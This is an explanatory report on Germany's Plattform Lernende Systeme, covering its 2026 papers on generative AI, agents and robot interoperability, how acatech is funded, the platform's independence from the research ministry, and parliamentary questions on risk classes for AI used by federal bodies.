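Plattform Lernende Systeme reported that the members wanted the government to be ambitious and to manage the work consistently. Eckert advised the government to consider early how the measures depend on one another. A data centre, for example, is of little use without people who can train models on it. Other members raised the roadmap's effects on work and sustainability, and how the government would explain it to the public. They also wanted funding rules that could keep up with the technology, and more support for frontier labs,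 which develop the most advanced AI.

Susanne Boll, who co-leads the group on business models, spoke about the economic potential of generative AI and AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. She put the potential market in the billions but said Germany was behind its competitors in private investment and new AI companies. Small and medium-sized firms produce almost half of the country's output, but relatively few use AI on a large scale. The members favoured regional networks where such firms could learn from researchers and each other. The platform is to study what makes AI succeed in key industries.

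Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a security researcher at TU Darmstadt, then turned to the risks of agents. AI helps defend computer systems but also creates new ways to attack them, and agents could automate attacks on a scale not seen before. Companies and public bodies are also building agents into critical infrastructure, where a fault or a break-in does more damage, so it is more important that people can keep the agents secure and under control. The committee concluded that research and public communication should address these risks and new kinds of attack more clearly, and that Germany needs specialists who can build and evaluate AI systems securely.

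### Papers of 2026

The working groups published their own papers on generative AI and agents. In the spring, members of three groups published a white paper on the responsible use of generative AI in companies. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the risks it covers include data protection, false answers, loss of expertise and growing dependence on AI. Cyberagentur, the federal agency for cybersecurity research, also publicised the paper in its *PLS White Paper* (2026) of 26 May, which lists its head of AI, Daniel Gille, as the scientific contact.

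A second white paper, on AI agents in companies, followed on 15 September. Its press release, idw's *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026), describes how agents plan a task, divide it up, and check and correct the results, while employees set the goals and step in when something is uncertain or dangerous. Rahild Neuburger of LMU Munich, a member of the group on work, said that people would have to decide well what to hand over to AI and would still need expert knowledge to check the results. Errors are a particular problem with agents because one mistake can grow from one step to the next.

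The release also cites an unnamed "renowned" study in which 95 per cent of companies could not show a measurable return on their investment in AI. An MIT project published the same figure in summer 2025. If that is the source, the figure was already a year old and is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The obstacles listed beside it, such as unreliable systems, high costs and unclear responsibility, are more useful to a company trying to understand why its pilot project has stalled.

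On 29 October the robotics group published a shorter paper on how robots from different makers can work together. idw's *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern* (2026) gives the example of a fire in a chemical factory, where a drone surveys the site, a robot dog searches places that are hard to reach and a vehicle carries material. The group distinguishes four levels on which such machines have to be compatible:

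- **Technical:** the machines have a connection. The dog's message reaches the vehicle.
- **Syntactic:** they use compatible data formats, so the vehicle can read the message.
- **Semantic:** they understand the information in the same way. The vehicle can tell that the message is about a leaking tank.
- **Pragmatic:** they understand what an action would lead to in the situation. The vehicle keeps away from the tank.

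Until now, engineers have mostly relied on common standards, which take a lot of work and are often inflexible. Beyerer expects large AI models to help with the semantic level and perhaps the pragmatic one, because they have general knowledge about the world that nobody has to write into a standard. The models would have to be reliable, since a robot that misjudges a leaking tank can make the fire worse.

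## Who pays, and how independent the platform is

The research ministry funds the platform, but acatech also works for other ministries, the states and the EU, so its own finances affect how much it depends on any one of them.

### How acatech is financed

The federal government and the states fund acatech jointly under an agreement of October 2008. The academy also has an entry in the register where organisations that lobby the parliament or the government disclose their finances. The amounts in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) are for 2022 and add up to about 17.8 million euros of public money:

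| Funder | Purpose | Million euros |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | basic funding | 1.24 to 1.25 |
| States | basic funding | 1.24 to 1.25 |
| Bavaria | additional share as the host state | 1.24 to 1.25 |
| Federal government and states | projects | 13.49 to 13.50 |
| European Union | projects | 0.61 to 0.62 |

Unlike basic funding, which acatech receives whatever it works on, project money stops when a project ends. Since federal and state project grants made up about three quarters of the total, acatech regularly needs new projects to keep its staff. The research ministry regularly funds such projects. According to acatech's *Jahresbericht 2022*, the ministry also funded a study of hydrogen imports from Australia and, with the economics ministry, a guide to building a hydrogen economy.

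Private money is harder to assess. The academy reported no gifts above 20,000 euros for 2022, but the entry does not give its total income, so smaller contributions from companies could still total a substantial amount. Companies also have a say in acatech through its senate.

The federal government and the states fund acatech to strengthen initiatives that promote technology in Germany and, above all, public understanding of why new technologies matter. An academy with this task can criticise a particular use of AI, but it is less likely to ask whether Germany needs AI at all.

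### What the ministry pays for the platform

No figure for the platform's funding is readily available. acatech's entry in the Lobbyregister gives only a combined total for all its national project grants. The amount may still be listed in the Förderkatalog, an online database of many federal ministry grants. The type and length of the grant are also unclear, but a project grant is much more likely than basic funding because the platform has its own task and office.

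The size of the office allows a rough estimate of the platform's costs. At the end of 2020 it had the equivalent of seven full-time posts, which would cost between 500,000 and 700,000 euros a year at public-sector pay. Events, publications and the website add to that, but the experts work for free. The total may have been around a million euros a year, and it has probably risen since, because the office now has more staff.

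This is little compared with what the ministry spends on AI, however one counts it. In November 2023 the ministry answered questions about its AI action plan from the CDU/CSU, then in opposition. The reply, the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), puts the ministry's AI spending at 17.4 million euros in 2017 and 120.2 million in 2021. The 2017 figure is far below the 92.4 million the ministry had reported earlier, because the new figure covers only budget items the ministry could clearly separate from other subjects.

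### Mission KI and ESYS

Mission KI, another acatech project, is far bigger. In a press release, Mission KI (2023) put its federal funding at 32 million euros, enough to pay the platform's 2020 staff for about 50 years. acatech set up Mission KI with the digital ministry to develop test standards and a voluntary quality label for AI, connect collections of data across industries, and open two centres where people and companies can try out AI. The platform's work costs much less because it mainly organises discussions and publishes papers.

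An academy that earns money from AI projects has a financial interest in giving advice that leads to more of them. acatech has tried to keep its advice separate from such projects. Its *Jahresbericht 2023* lists the platform among its programmes for scientific advice, and Mission KI among its "transfer" projects, which put research into practice. In October 2024 the academy also set up a legally separate foundation, the acatech Stiftung, to support transfer projects. acatech said this drew a clear line between those projects and its independent advice. The separation is useful, although the foundation still carries the academy's name.

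ESYS (*Energiesysteme der Zukunft*, "Energy Systems of the Future") resembles the platform more closely, because it also brings experts together to advise politicians. acatech leads it on behalf of three academy organisations. On 16 December 2025 Dorothee Bär gave their presidents a notice that made the research ministry's funding for ESYS permanent. The joint announcement by acatech, Leopoldina and Akademienunion, *Wissenschaftliche Beratung zur Energiewende* (2025), does not include the amount.

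Permanent funding makes it easier for the platform to publish something the ministry dislikes. If the platform still has a temporary grant, a minister could decide not to renew it, which gives the managing office a reason to stay on good terms with the ministry.

ESYS is also led differently. Claudia Eckert chairs its board of trustees, and a directorate under the economist Andreas Löschel approves its publications before the academies release them. The announcement mentions no role for the minister in either body. The research ministry can evidently fund expert advice without co-chairing the group that gives it, so it co-chaired the platform by choice.

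### The "independent broker"

The platform can fairly claim to be independent of the people it brings together when, for example, doctors, patients and manufacturers discuss AI in hospitals, because the research ministry that funds it has no direct stake in the outcome. Independence from the ministry is harder to claim in debates about research funding, regulation or the government's own use of AI, where the ministry does have a stake.

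The main argument against the platform's independence concerns its steering committee. The research minister co-chairs the committee, and her ministry appoints its members and funds the platform. No published account describes a minister blocking a paper or removing a critic. But a minister with these powers would rarely need to do either, since members and staff can guess what would be unwelcome and leave it out.

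Several organisations on the committee also receive research money from the ministry. The annex to the federal government's reply of November 2023 lists four grants to Infineon and its Dresden subsidiary, together worth almost four million euros, and one of 460,000 euros to a Continental subsidiary. Fraunhofer and KIT appear in it repeatedly, and DFKI receives extra money as one of Germany's six AI competence centres. This isn't improper, and a committee without any such organisations would lack much of the country's expertise in AI. But when members ask for more support for AI research, they are often asking for money that their own employers could receive.

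The working groups are in a stronger position. Their members sign the papers with their own names and earn their living elsewhere, so a professor with a permanent post risks little by annoying the ministry. The 2019 paper on discrimination, for instance, discussed an independent monitoring body, which neither industry nor the government had much reason to want.

acatech also has rules for advising politicians and the public. In the lobby register, it names its guidelines of September 2018 as its code of conduct. Rules of this kind can commit the academy, but they cannot commit the minister who shares the chair with its president.

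Direct access to the minister is more ambiguous. Members can tell her in person that a policy is failing, which is more useful than a paper that nobody in the ministry reads. But members who value this access may soften their criticism to keep it.

The published accounts of the committee's recent meetings contain no open disagreement with the ministry. The closest thing to criticism came at the 16th meeting, when members asked for measurable targets but did not question the government's plan itself. The platform writes these accounts and has little reason to publicise a quarrel with its funder, so they may leave out sharper exchanges.

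It is therefore reasonable to call the experts who write the papers independent, but not the committee that sets the platform's strategy. On its English website, Plattform Lernende Systeme describes itself more modestly and more accurately as "a forum for exchange and cooperation".

### Influence on the government

It is hard to show that the government has acted on the platform's advice. The ministry said in its November 2023 reply that its AI action plan drew on talks with experts from science, business and society, but it did not mention the platform there. The CDU/CSU had also asked for a list of Bettina Stark-Watzinger's meetings with the AI industry. The ministry answered that it had kept no complete record and was not obliged to. Without such records, outsiders can rarely trace a policy to whoever suggested it.

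A dispute over risk classes provides more specific evidence. A risk-class model sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the higher classes. In 2019 the government's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, from systems that need no special checks to those the state should ban.

The platform's experts have worked on a similar idea called "criticality", which depends on how people use a system as well as on the technology. A program that sorts letters by subject can do little damage in a post room, but the same program could cause serious harm if an authority used it to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks. An authority that followed this approach would assess each use before introducing a system and add safeguards, such as human review, where an error could hurt someone.

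### The questions in parliament

In spring 2023 Anke Domscheit-Berg, Petra Sitte, Nicole Gohlke and other members of the opposition party Die Linke complained that federal bodies had not applied the recommendations on risk classes from the platform, the Data Ethics Commission and parliament's own commission of inquiry on AI. An earlier inquiry had found more than 80 AI applications in use across the ministries and their agencies. The members concluded that the government was using AI without systematically weighing the risks, and asked which risk-class model it had applied to each system.

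The research ministry sent the federal government's answer in May 2023. For individual systems, the government referred the members to tables in an annex, but it withheld information about the police and intelligence services. The members had also asked about a test phase for developing suitable risk classes. The government replied that this phase was still under way and gave one example of progress, guidelines that authorities in labour and social administration had adopted for themselves. It did not mention the platform in either reply or respond to the complaint that federal bodies had ignored the platform's advice.

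Two and a half years later, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2025), in *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, repeated the complaint for Die Linke in almost the same words. By then the number of applications had passed 200, and the EU's AI Act, which has its own risk classes, was in force. The members asked how the government classified each system under the Act and which model it used for systems the Act does not cover. They also asked what the test phase had produced since 2022, who was responsible for it and when it would end.

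The new digital ministry sent the answer on 21 November 2025. The Bundesregierung (2025) again withheld most of the information about the police and intelligence services, and this time also about the defence ministry. It argued that details of the systems could reveal how these bodies work and what they can do. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public unable to check whether anyone has assessed the risks in areas where a wrong result could deprive people of their freedom or their lives.

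The complaint is limited as evidence because it came from an opposition party, combined the advice of three bodies and did not cite a particular paper by the platform. Individual authorities may also have assessed their systems carefully without a common model. But three groups of experts had given the government similar advice, and in 2023 it was still testing how to put that advice into practice.

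Part of the explanation may be that the platform has access to the research minister, who can fund studies of risk classes but does not decide how other ministries use software. In 2023 the interior ministry was building the advice centre for AI in the federal administration, and the finance ministry ran a second centre for technical work. Neither ministry has a seat on the platform's steering committee.

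The exchanges are also slight evidence of the platform's independence. Opposition members twice used its advice to criticise the government, although a government minister was co-chairing the platform each time. They evidently did not regard the advice as the government's own opinion.
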